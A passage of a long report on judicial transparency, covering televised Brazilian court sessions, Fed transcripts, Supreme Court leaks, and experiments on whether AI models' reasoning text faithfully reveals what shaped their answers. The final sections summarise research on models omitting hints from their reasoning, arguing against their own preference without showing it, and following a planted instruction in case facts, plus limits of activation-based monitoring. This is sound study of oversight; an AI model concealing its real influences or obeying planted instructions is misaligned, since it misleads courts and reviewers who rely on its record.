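Hartmann, Almeida and colleagues (2017), in *A influência da TV Justiça no processo decisório do STF*, studied a sample of 733 decisions by the full court between 1992 and 2013. They found that decisions and debates were longer after television arrived, even when they controlled for other factors. Their sample covers every type of case the full court hears, so it represents the court's work better than Lopes's does. But they had no comparison group, so they cannot rule out that opinions would have grown longer anyway. They also note that longer rulings could defeat the purpose of broadcasting,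 because fewer people will read or watch them.

Lopes concludes that the justices behave like politicians and use free airtime to promote themselves. He compares them with members of the US Congress, whose sessions grew longer after C-SPAN began televising them. But page counts can't establish that the justices' motive is self-promotion. A justice who knows the country is watching may write more because she has thought harder about the case, and a long discussion may mean that her colleagues are testing her argument.

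### What the justices told an interviewer

Interviews with the justices are better evidence of their motives. For *Big Brother is Watching the Court* (2018), da Silva interviewed nine serving and eight retired justices between 2011 and 2013, promising them confidentiality. Most said it is hard to abandon an opinion after stating it in public. One thought some colleagues would have changed their minds if the court had discussed the case privately first, but were afraid of the embarrassment of backing down in public. Another opposed private meetings on the merits of a case, but admitted that in private he could ask a colleague questions that would reveal his own ignorance if he asked them on television.

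Several justices complained that colleagues performed for the cameras. One retired justice remembered a colleague who agreed with the rapporteur, and telling him to say so and finish. The colleague turned towards the camera and replied that people out there were listening to him. Justices usually said that television affected the others but not themselves, and only one remarked that everyone would probably say this.

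Nearly all of them still favoured deliberating in public. But when da Silva asked them to design their ideal court, only four of the 17 included live broadcasts. Most had no hope of ending the broadcasts, which they most often described as "irreversible".

These interviews make Lopes's explanation more believable, though they can't show how large the effect was. Some of the retired justices, such as Francisco Rezek, who left in 1997, were also comparing the televised court with one they had known long before.

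The earlier court also held private "sessions of the council" before controversial cases. One retired justice recalled colleagues changing their opinions during these sessions. Two others said the sessions faded away after Marco Aurélio Mello joined the court in 1990, because he refused to take part or came only to protest. So some of the harm that the justices blame on the cameras may have come from the loss of these private meetings.

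### Did television produce more dissent?

In Lopes's full data, television nearly doubled the odds that a justice would dissent in a federal case, relative to the change in state cases. The effect disappeared when he removed the first and last five years. An earlier study by Rosevear, Hartmann and Arguelhes, which da Silva discusses, found no statistical difference in how often the court was unanimous in the two periods. Da Silva points out that this doesn't contradict the justices he interviewed. They complained that colleagues who agreed with the rapporteur now insisted on reading out their own opinions, which lengthens a session but doesn't make the decision less unanimous.

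*Dissenting Votes on the Brazilian Supreme Court* (Rosevear, Hartmann and Arguelhes, 2024) covers 2.23 million votes from over 420,000 decisions between 1988 and 2023. Dissents made up 5.5% of the full court's votes in 1998–2002, 7.5% in 2003–2007 and 3.1% in 2008–2012. If television encouraged dissent, either the effect did not last or something else outweighed it.

The court also decides cases in two panels of five justices, which it did not televise until 2020. In these panels, the share of dissenting votes rose from 0.9% in 1998–2002 to 2.5% in 2013–2017, while in the televised full court it fell from 5.5% to 3.2%. These percentages are not adjusted for any change in the mix of cases, but they don't support the idea that cameras make judges dissent more.

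Rosevear and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the court's dissenting votes to one justice, Marco Aurélio Mello. An average for the 11-member court can therefore mostly reflect his habits.

### Mexico and Switzerland

Mexico's Supreme Court also televises its deliberations, but a before-and-after comparison would be harder to interpret there. Lopes cites Jeffrey Staton, who argues that the court uses publicity strategically to build its legitimacy and power. A court that opens its meetings for that reason may be changing how it writes and argues at the same time, and a researcher could not easily separate those changes from the effects of televising.

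Swiss federal judges deliberate in public mainly when they disagree. A researcher who compared their public and private cases would therefore mostly be comparing hard cases with easy ones, and might wrongly conclude that an audience makes judges disagree. A better test would need cases that became public for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, such as a change in the rule.

### Why the two bodies reacted differently

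The Fed's committee and the Brazilian court reacted to a larger audience in some similar ways, although exchanges between members fell at the Fed and grew in Brazil. Members of both gave longer prepared speeches. There are also signs that they became less willing to change their minds, but the Brazilian evidence for this comes only from interviews.

Part of the explanation is probably how each body reaches decisions. Greenspan opened the policy discussion with a proposal, and the committee had a strong habit of agreeing with him. A member who objected stood out and was unlikely to change the result. In Brazil, every justice can publish an opinion, and the justices don't have to negotiate a joint text. Rosevear and colleagues also note that Brazilian lawyers do not see frequent dissent as a breach of professional norms, so a justice risks little by arguing on camera.

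Members of the Fed's committee and Brazilian justices also face different career pressures. A former president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank said that young presidents with a career to make and a family to feed were more cautious about opposing the governors. A Brazilian justice already has one of the highest jobs in the profession and can keep it until 75. A new member of the Fed's committee is also more likely to be unsure of her ability, which in theory favours conformity over showing off.

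Finally, the audiences want different things. Most readers of a Fed transcript five years later are specialists, and a foolish question may embarrass the member who asked it. A television viewer who can't follow the legal argument may still be impressed by a justice who speaks at length and wins an exchange. All these explanations are plausible, but with only two institutions that differ in so many ways, nobody can tell how much each explanation matters.

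A judge who reviews an AI adjudicator's draft also starts from a proposal she did not write. If she reacts as the Fed's newer members did, publishing her comments on the draft would lead her to study the file more closely but question the draft less. For a court that employs her mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, the loss would outweigh the gain.

### Delayed release and live broadcast

Delaying disclosure protects a decision that is still pending. If the Fed broadcast its meetings live, investors would trade on the remarks. In Brazil, a justice can pause a case mid-vote to study it further, and by the time the court resumes, the press may have reported how the other justices voted and how the public reacted. Keeping a committee's discussions private for five years prevents this kind of pressure.

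But the five-year delay did not stop members of the Fed's committee from changing how they spoke. Hansen and colleagues argue that concern for reputation is the main motive that remains with a delay this long, and five years is short enough to matter to someone in the middle of a career. Greenspan had warned about ideas that would "soon" become public, so the delay addressed part of his objection. No one knows whether immediate release would have made debate even more guarded, because the Fed has never tried it.

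Publishing transcripts after a delay has another advantage for central banks that courts can seldom get. By the time the public reads a transcript, it knows what happened to inflation and employment, and can credit a member who was right when her colleagues were wrong. According to Prat's theory, this discourages conformity.

If a court published a judge's changes to AI drafts only after she had left the bench, she would have much less reason to worry about her reputation. But the public would have to wait, perhaps for decades, to see how much of her work the AI had done.

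Some Brazilian justices have suggested broadcasting edited recordings, which would keep their worst quarrels off the air. Da Silva doubts that editing would change how the justices behave in session, and notes that somebody would have to decide what to cut.

Hansen and colleagues prefer to separate exploratory talk from prepared statements. At the Bank of England, members of the rate-setting committee spent the first day of each meeting in open debate and the second reading out prepared explanations of their views. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but none of the first. This gives members a reason to prepare their statements well, and they can still risk saying something foolish on the first day. But the public sees only the reasons that members chose to present. A court that publishes its opinions and keeps its discussions secret already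 discloses that much, without an eight-year delay.

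## Case reports: leaked memos and opened papers at the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court still deliberates in secret, but outsiders have read parts of its discussions in leaked documents and in dead justices' papers. These documents can show what a published ruling left out. They are weaker evidence of how disclosure changes a court, because outsiders cannot see how the justices have talked to each other since the disclosures.

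### The Dobbs draft

In May 2022, the news site Politico published Justice Samuel Alito's draft opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The draft overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right. The final opinion, issued about two months later, kept nearly all of the draft and added replies to the other justices. The leak therefore gave the public early notice of the result, but the Court soon published nearly all of the same legal reasoning itself.

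Chief Justice Roberts wrote separately that he would have upheld Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks without deciding whether to abolish the right to abortion altogether. No other justice joined this middle position, and the published opinions did not reveal whether the justices had been negotiating or whether the result had still been open in May. According to a New York Times report quoted in Hot Air's *DOJ Turns Dobbs Leak Into Criminal Investigation* (2026), some justices were still pursuing a compromise that might have saved part of the federal right, and publication of the leaked draft ended those efforts.

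This fits Howard's argument that judges find it harder to drop a position once the public knows they hold it. After the leak, a justice who left the majority would have seemed frightened by the protesters. But the compromise needed one of the five justices in the majority to change sides, and perhaps none would have switched even without the leak.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Many conservatives suspect a liberal who hoped to derail the ruling, and many liberals suspect a conservative who wanted to stop anyone leaving the majority. Alito says he has a good idea who did it and that the leaker wanted to prevent his draft from becoming the ruling. He finds it implausible that any of the five justices in the majority would have made themselves targets for assassination, although that does not rule out a sympathetic clerk. Both theories assume that publicity affects votes, but in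 opposite directions. The majority held, which could mean that publicity hardened it or made no difference.

In June 2022, police arrested an armed man who had travelled from California to kill Justice Kavanaugh. Justice Barrett told Congress that her security detail sent her home with a bulletproof vest around the time of the leak, according to CNN's transcript, *Supreme Court Justices Testify on Capitol Hill* (2026). The ruling would probably have brought threats even without a leak. But while a case is pending, killing one member of a five-justice majority could change the result, so a leak before the ruling creates a danger that later disclosure does not. A leaked AI draft could create the same danger for the judge who has yet to sign it.

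### What the 2016 order left out

In 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Power Plan, a rule meant to cut power plants' carbon dioxide emissions to about 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. States and companies challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused to suspend it while the case was pending. They then asked the Supreme Court, which suspended the rule by 5 votes to 4 on 9 February 2016.

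The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order in Pending Case* (2016) is five sentences long. It suspends the rule, states when the suspension will end, and names the four justices who would have denied the suspension. It gives no reasons, and none of the four published a dissenting opinion.

The New York Times' *Read the Supreme Court’s Shadow Papers* (2026) reproduces 16 pages of memos that the justices exchanged before the order. On 5 February, the day after the government's response arrived, Roberts circulated his vote to suspend the rule. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction". Roberts wrote that past rules had let plants comply by installing equipment such as scrubbers, whereas the EPA now wanted companies to close coal plants and invest in gas or renewables. He doubted that Congress had authorised such a large change.

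Roberts also argued that waiting would do harm the Court could not undo. The EPA's own model predicted that coal production for power plants would fall by 2.0% in 2016 and 4.3% in 2018. He did not want another ruling to come too late to matter. In 2015, the Court had ruled against the EPA's limits on mercury, and a day later the agency remarked that most plants had already complied or nearly done so.

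Justice Breyer proposed refusing the states' request for now and telling them they could come back if the EPA would not give them more time. Justice Kagan agreed with him. She thought the ordinary meaning of "system" was broad enough to cover the EPA's plan. She added in a footnote that another part of the Act says "best available control technology", a phrase that fitted the challengers' reading much better. The parties had not discussed how the two phrases were related.

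The six contrary runs in the water case contain the same kind of argument, based on the clause about repairs. Readers of the 2016 order could not tell that a justice had found such a clause. The Court did not publicly explain its view of the statute until 2022, when it held 6–3 in later litigation, with Kagan dissenting, that the Act did not authorise the plan's approach.

Justice Kennedy, who cast the deciding vote, explained it to his colleagues in three sentences. He expected the Court to suspend the rule in four to six months anyway, and thought it fairer to the parties to do so now. Goldsmith (2026), in *The NYT and the 'Shadow Papers'*, points out that Roberts had not offered this reason. A well-argued majority opinion based on Roberts's memos could therefore have left out what persuaded Kennedy. The 14 runs that find a breach in the water case may also do so for different reasons,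 and a ruling based on only one of them would hide those differences.

The memos also show some of the evidence the justices used. Roberts cited an estimate that the plan would cost up to $480 billion between 2017 and 2031, though he conceded that he thought the figure was high, given its sources. A memo that appears to be by Justice Sotomayor called the estimate probably biased and contrasted it with the EPA's estimate of $5.1 billion to $8.4 billion a year in 2030. According to The New Republic's *Chief Justice John Roberts Sounds a Lot Like the Fossil Fuel Lobby*, two coal companies that had asked the Court to suspend the plan belonged to an industry group connected with the study behind the estimate Roberts cited. Anyone could have looked into the study's funding in 2016, but the public could not have known that Roberts was relying on it.

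### Reading memos written for colleagues

Published opinions are written to stand alone, but an outsider who reads a memo may not know what its author took for granted. Bloomberg Government's *Shadow Docket Memos Reveal Uneven Reliance on Officials' Remarks* (2026) criticizes Roberts for not considering the harm that suspending the plan would do to the government and the environment. Jonathan Adler, a law professor interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Leaked Emergency Docket Memos Show Early Supreme Court Split* (2026), replies that every justice already knew that blocking a government policy does harm, so they wrote about the points that needed discussion. His explanation is plausible, but it could also serve as an excuse if Roberts had overlooked the harm.

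Readers also disagree about how sincere the memos are. In *The Substance of the Clean Power Plan Memos* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Josh Blackman trusts Roberts's internal memos more than his majority opinions, which he finds guarded. Gregory Magarian, a former Supreme Court clerk, warns against reading too much into the memos. He suggests that the liberal justices may have been diplomatic because they still hoped to win a fifth vote. A justice writing a private memo doesn't have to worry about newspapers, but she still has to persuade her colleagues.

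Baude (2026), in *The Non-Scandalous Clean Power Plan Memos*, thinks the public learned very little from the memos. The parties had already made most of the arguments in them, and careful observers had correctly guessed why the majority acted. He considers the leak the biggest scandal, because it will damage the Court's internal culture and do little good. He is largely right about Roberts's memos, but his account doesn't explain how an observer would have guessed Kennedy's reason or found Kagan's footnote.

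A court can explain its orders without disclosing its deliberations, and a short published opinion would have given much of the information the memos did. In July 2026, Kagan told Congress that lower courts had struggled to interpret some of the Court's unexplained orders, and that the Court now gives reasons more often.

The leaked set also contains nothing from Justices Scalia, Thomas or Ginsburg, all of whom voted. They may have written nothing, or the source may have lacked their memos or held them back. The memo attributed to Sotomayor is unsigned and dated 16 February, a week after the order. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a word processor probably updated the date when someone opened the file to print it. Alito had already responded to a point by "Sonia" in his memo of 7 February, which suggests that the Sotomayor memo was written by then.

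Selective leaks would be a greater problem with an AI adjudicator, because there would be more material to select from. Someone who wanted to discredit the ruling in the water case could leak one of the six contrary runs. Readers might take that run for the adjudicator's true conclusion, unless the court had already published the 14-to-6 tally.

### Papers opened, sealed and burned

US law requires the executive branch to preserve its records, but each justice owns his or her papers and may keep, release or destroy them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the Supreme Court locks away its own history*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes the 1993 release of Justice Thurgood Marshall's papers. Marshall died that January, and the Library of Congress then opened the papers without an announcement. The Washington Post published detailed accounts of the justices' debates, drawing on the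 archive, which included records only two years old.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist accused the library of "bad judgment", and Marshall's family wanted the papers resealed. The library said it had followed Marshall's instructions, and it kept the papers open. The justices later discussed a common timetable for releasing their papers but could not agree on one.

Justice Harry Blackmun let the public see his papers five years after his death. Harold Koh, his former clerk, recalls him saying that educating the public mattered more than sparing the justices embarrassment. When the papers opened in 2004, they showed that Blackmun had relied heavily on his clerks. They also showed that in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) the Court had nearly overturned *Roe* before a group of centrist justices privately worked out how to preserve the right to abortion. The published ruling had named the three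 justices who jointly wrote its main opinion, but outsiders did not realise how nearly the other side had won.

*Casey* and *Dobbs* are too few cases to separate the effect of the *Dobbs* leak from the effect of the justices' views. Secret talks saved the right to abortion in 1992, and talks interrupted by the leak failed to save it in 2022. But the Court had different members by then, and the majority in *Dobbs* may have been firmer from the start.

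Other justices have left historians less. Justice Black had his notes of the justices' discussions burned, so anyone studying his cases must rely on what his colleagues wrote down. Scalia died in 2016 without leaving instructions for his papers. His family later gave them to Harvard Law School, which will not open the files on a case while any other judge who took part in it is alive. Ginsburg put a similar condition on her Supreme Court case files at the Library of Congress. Her files on any case she heard with Justice Gorsuch will therefore stay sealed until at least 2057 if he lives to 90.

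After Scalia's death, Roberts led the other justices in private talks about sealing their papers for longer and more uniformly. People who knew of the talks told the Times that the justices reached a consensus, but their accounts of its terms differed.

The justices defend this secrecy by arguing that it protects candor and the Court's authority, but some scholars question whether those reasons justify keeping papers closed long after a justice has retired. The legal historian Stuart Banner adds that the papers matter more when the Court decides more cases without full opinions. If the papers stay closed for decades, they will probably open too late for anyone to use them to challenge a doctrine.

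The secrecy is also uneven. Each year about three dozen new law clerks may read some of the old case files in the Court's basement. Law firms pay former clerks signing bonuses as high as $500,000, and some former clerks told the Times that plenty of details slip out to clients. A company may therefore know more about how the justices bargain than a household that can't afford such a firm.

### Nondisclosure agreements and a criminal investigation

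In November 2024, Roberts began requiring the Court's employees to sign nondisclosure agreements. The public learned of them from another leak, to the New York Times, in February 2026. Vladeck sees nothing inherently sinister in writing down a rule that employees already followed, but he thinks people would forgive the agreements more easily if the Court were more open in other ways (*The Court's True Transparency Problem(s)*). Barrett confirmed the agreements in July 2026 and said their exceptions for whistleblowers go beyond what federal law requires. The Court has also begun tracking who has access to documents and who handles printed copies.

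The agreements did not prevent the publication of the 2016 memos, but that does not prove they are useless. The source may have left the Court before anyone had to sign, and nobody can count leaks the agreements may have prevented.

Justice Kagan told a House committee in July 2026 that the Court works best when justices are fully open with each other, but that "you pull back" if you expect your views on the front page of a newspaper. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justices Kagan and Barrett on the SCOTUS Leaks* (2026) also quotes her more cautious remarks to the Senate, where she said that leaks dramatically change how the justices work, then added "or at least has the potential to do so". Her evidence is first-hand, but she gave no example of a discussion spoiled by a leak, and could hardly have done so without revealing the discussion.

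Gorsuch made a similar argument in May, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Amid Leaks, Justice Gorsuch Says US Supreme Court Needs Room* (2026). He said the justices need to talk quietly to find where they can agree. He also said everything he thinks about a case is on the printed page, but that cannot be true when the Court rules without giving reasons.

Stephanie Barclay, a law professor who clerked for Gorsuch, warns that justices and clerks cannot deliberate candidly if anyone with access can use a tentative vote or draft against them. The 2016 memos contain remarks that this fear might suppress. Kagan admitted that she could not tell with any confidence which side would win, and Breyer called the legal questions difficult. But no one outside the Court can tell whether the justices have stopped writing such things. Hansen and colleagues could compare the Fed's discussions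 before and after members learned of the transcripts. A similar study of the Court would need memos from before and after the leaks, and most of those may stay sealed for decades. Some may not survive, because the justices and their staff now do part of their work by email and text, and people familiar with the Court know of no consistent procedure for saving those messages.

The Court's own search for the *Dobbs* leaker ended in January 2023 without identifying anyone, after investigators interviewed 97 employees. Castro (2026), in *DOJ launches criminal probe into Supreme Court*, reported on 5 November 2026 that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation and that prosecutors had recently issued grand jury subpoenas. It is unclear what crime they could charge. Fernández, in *Trump’s DOJ looking at criminal investigation over Supreme Court abortion ruling leak*, notes that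 no federal statute specifically forbids disclosing the Court's drafts. Prosecutors might instead allege theft of government property or false statements to the Court's investigators. The time limit for some possible charges expires in spring 2027.

David Edwards's *Jeanine Pirro quietly revives grand jury hunt to unmask Supreme Court leaker* summarises Times reporting that the Court, if it cooperates, may have to give prosecutors access to its employees and to files on the justices' private deliberations in *Dobbs*. Michael Dorf, a constitutional lawyer at Cornell, says that if the leak was not a crime, the investigation could amount to the executive branch harassing the judiciary. It could also let prosecutors who answer to the president read what the justices wrote to one another in confidence. People who want the leaker caught can answer that an unpunished leak invites more.

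## Experiments on AI models: is the record accurate, and does observation change it?

Researchers can ask an AI model the same question many times and change one thing each time. Nobody can rerun a Supreme Court case without the leak to see whether the justices would have spoken more freely. Experiments on models suggest that their reasoning text usually reveals more of what influenced an answer than the answer does, but still leaves out a good deal. There is less evidence on whether observation changes that text. In one experiment, telling models that people were monitoring their reasoning hardly changed how often they mentioned hints in the question. In another, it changed a model's vocabulary.

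Researchers have used legal case summaries, extracts and exam answers to test whether a model's verdict depends on the law it cites and whether a model gives the same answer twice. None of these tests examined a complete ruling by a system that a court uses. The evidence on hints, activations and observation comes mostly from non-legal tasks, such as general-knowledge questions and debates, so applying it to rulings is an inference.

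### The hint test

To check whether reasoning text reveals what produced an answer, a researcher needs independent evidence of what produced it. In the hint test, she gets this evidence by asking a multiple-choice question twice. She first asks it without a hint and notes the model's answer, say B. She then adds a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, and she checks whether the reasoning text mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which the text acknowledges the hint.

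Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models followed cues their explanations never mentioned. In 2025, an Anthropic study called *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the study's rates below 20%. In the Anthropic study, reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, which suggests that a long record is not necessarily candid.

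Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates than smaller ones.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the two studies counted acknowledgments differently. A second counting method raised Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. A court that read "this model is 75% faithful" in a supplier's brochure would need to ask which hints the supplier used and who decided what counted as an acknowledgment.

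The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Text acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

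The two hints with the lowest rates most resemble the contents of a court file, which often includes earlier decisions and experts' opinions. But models sometimes change their answers at random, and if one happened to switch to the hinted option, a text that didn't mention the hint would be accurate. This matters most for the "earlier conversation" hint, whose low rate may be partly noise because it changed only about 11% of answers, while the stolen answer key changed about 54%.

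Nobody plants hints in a real case, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful text without them, including answers that models reached by plainly illogical steps. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, to look for such steps in their own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 questions in which human checkers had confirmed an illogical step. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so a court could not simply ask the model to review its own record.

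### What the reasoning text adds to the answer

A court deciding what to disclose can usefully compare a reader who has the reasoning text with one who has only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) made this comparison for 10,506 answers that hints had changed. Only the reasoning text mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. A reader with only the answer would therefore see the hint mentioned about 33% of the time, compared with about 88% for a reader with both.

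This is the best experimental reason for giving a reviewer the reasoning text as well as the ruling. If the newborn in the water case influenced the outcome, the 600,000 words of reasoning would probably be more likely to show it than the 4,000-word ruling. Young found a similar gap between reasoning texts and answers, widest for some of the models with the most faithful reasoning text. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

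The gap may be smaller for rulings, because an answer to a multiple-choice question can be a sentence or two, while a 4,000-word ruling has more room to mention an influence. Young also counted keywords for this comparison, so a text that mentioned the professor only to dismiss him would count as an acknowledgment. A reviewer who finds "newborn" in the reasoning text has found something worth testing but doesn't yet know whether it affected the result.

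Where an influence enters the file also affects whether the text mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave 15 models identical cues either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. What the text reported depended on where the cue was and how directly it stated a preference. Making the GPT-OSS models reason for longer produced more mentions everywhere, but both differences remained. So a reviewer who finds that the text discloses the influence of something in the household's complaint cannot assume that it discloses as reliably the influence of a document the system retrieved.

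### When the model needs the text

The hint test may underestimate how faithful reasoning text is, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, who found that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model calculating a deadline from several time limits and public holidays would probably have to write down the intermediate dates, and an error in one of them would carry through to the result. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests for this dependence by inserting errors into the text and checking whether the rest of it follows them. It argues that task difficulty affects how much the text contributes.

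If this is right, a legal record will be more reliable in some places than in others. Tracing which version of the charter was in force takes several steps, so the text should be a good guide to how the model did it. But a model could decide in one step whether a trickle counts as "cutting off" and then discuss the question for pages. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that reasoning text can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has reached its answer. In the water case, a reader might find 10,000 words weighing two readings of the charter, most of them written after the model had reached its decision.

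Another way to judge an explanation is to ask whether it helps people predict what the model will do next, which matters to the next household whose water pressure drops. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations do help, but it includes a case where one was misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced, and kept the occupation the same, the prediction reversed. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because the researchers changed both, the example doesn't show which one mattered, and they chose it to illustrate a misleading explanation. Still, a discrimination lawyer would want to run the same test on an AI adjudicator.

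### Does the verdict depend on the law it cites?

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, come closest to testing fidelity review. They asked open-weight models whether the facts of a case showed a breach of a particular legal provision, then asked the same about an unrelated provision. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model should find a breach of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. If it gives the same verdict both times, the article it cites may have little influence on the verdict.

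Across the tests, the models named the right provision in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, partly because their instructions told them to. Their verdicts changed much less reliably, between 30.0% and 76.7% of the time on human rights and US Supreme Court cases, depending on the model and the test. The Supreme Court test asked only which area of law a case belonged to, so it is weaker evidence about rulings.

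These figures exaggerate the problem, because two provisions can properly lead to the same verdict. A fairer measure counts only pairs of questions with opposite correct answers. In a test on confidentiality agreements, Sadhu and colleagues had 12 such pairs for each model, and the verdict changed in 50.0% to 66.7% of them. A model that understood both clauses would have changed its verdict every time.

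But when a model gives the same answer to two questions with opposite correct answers, one of its answers is wrong. The result therefore mixes unfaithful reasoning with ordinary mistakes. These models answered only 57.7% to 76.7% of the contract questions correctly. Either fault would matter to a litigant, but a reviewer can catch a plain misreading of a clause by comparing the ruling with the text.

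In another of their tests, the models had to choose which of five legal holdings fitted an extract from a US court decision. Replacing the name of the precedent in the extract with the invented "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 21.7% of a model's choices, and none for some models. These low rates are not necessarily a fault, because the rest of the extract may have contained everything the model needed, and a good lawyer might also choose the right holding without knowing the name of the case.

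A more worrying test added a false "registry note" to the facts of human rights cases, with an instruction to find a violation whatever the evidence. The five models given this test found a violation in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. They would have found one in many of those cases anyway. The note changed the verdict in 18.5% to 41.4%, which is still a large effect for one sentence. A reviewer would catch such a note by reading the inputs, without needing the reasoning text.

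Sadhu and colleagues used about 30 cases per model in each test, and none of their models is among the strongest available. Rephrasing a question without changing its meaning also altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Their method may be more useful to a court than their percentages. In the water case, a reviewer could replace the charter's clause with one that forbids only "complete disconnection" and rerun the file. If the adjudicator still found a breach in 14 of 20 runs, it would be hard to believe that its discussion of the words "cut off", however well written, explained the finding.

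### Reading the activations

Researchers can also look for influences in the model's activations, which they don't have to take from anything it writes. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a recent method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, they find the pattern of activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that word at some later point. They can then take the activations at any moment and list the words whose patterns are strongest. The calculation is

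lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where h is the activations at one stage of processing. J is the average effect that small changes at that stage have on the final stage, estimated from 1,000 texts. After norm has rescaled the result, W turns it into a score for every word, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one.

The list can contain assessments that appear nowhere in the text. In one example, a user wrote that all their pain had gone after taking Tylenol. When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, "safe" and "maximum" were near the top of the list before the model began its reply. When the dose was 8,000 mg, the list had "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING".

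These words can affect the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the activations, and when the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similarly, if "baby" was strong in the activations in the water case, a technician reviewing the case could remove its pattern and see whether findings of breach became less common.

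Another experiment more closely resembles a judge keeping an objection to herself. Gurnee and colleagues identified which of two options Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, then wrote the opening of its reply to choose the other. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the model's activations. In 88% of cases, the model then argued for the option it had not preferred without showing the conflict in its text. An AI adjudicator whose operator had dictated the result might have a similar trace in its activations, although nobody has tested this on legal decisions.

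According to Anthropic, the patterns the method can read account for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity and hold a few dozen concepts at a time. The method lists single words, and some lists make no sense to anyone. Even a list that makes sense doesn't show how its words are related, so one containing "utility", "household" and "unfair" would not reveal who was being unfair to whom.

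Well-practised behaviour can also bypass these patterns. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations of a model reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A habit of favouring utilities could work the same way and leave nothing on the list. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that reading these patterns is enough to monitor a model. An alarming word would give a court good reason to investigate, but the absence of one would prove little. Most of the published evidence also comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, though the company has released the code and a demonstration on open-weight models.

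### Split runs and secret votes

If the operator in the water case publishes only the majority's ruling, the household and the utility cannot tell how close the case was, just as parties before the EU court cannot. Unlike dissenting judges, the six contrary runs are not people who will apply their own view in the next case, but the parties lose the same information.

An operator that runs the model only once hides more, because there is no vote to disclose. If the model finds a breach 70% of the time, a single run has a 30% chance of finding no breach. Taking the majority of 20 runs reduces that chance to about 2%, with a further 3% chance of a tie. Running the case many times makes the outcome less arbitrary even if the operator never publishes the tally.

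A model can give the same answer on every run even when a case is hard. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used only cases that had divided human judges, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on most of them. Over all its runs, it agreed with the court's majority only 52.9% of the time. A human court would have published a dissent in each of these cases, but the model's 20 runs would usually not have shown that the case was open to dispute.

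The three models in the study were also unstable on mostly different questions. All three gave split answers on only 24 of the 500, compared with about 12 expected by chance alone. Splits therefore seem to depend at least as much on the model as on the law. This weakens the case for treating them as a sign of legal difficulty, but all the questions were hard by design, so the study could not show whether easy ones cause fewer splits.

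Some newer models are stable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each regrade the same 15 pieces of work from a Thai bar exam three times, with randomness set to zero. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a model's own earlier grades, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. However, giving an essay nearly the same mark is easier than giving a close case the same verdict, because a small change in marks affects the result only when the candidate is near the pass line.

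Averages over many cases are steadier than single results. When the AI judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* compared two chatbots, its verdicts on some comparisons changed between runs, but the overall winner was the same in all ten. Statistics on how often an adjudicator finds for households could therefore be reliable even if its ruling in a particular household's case was not.

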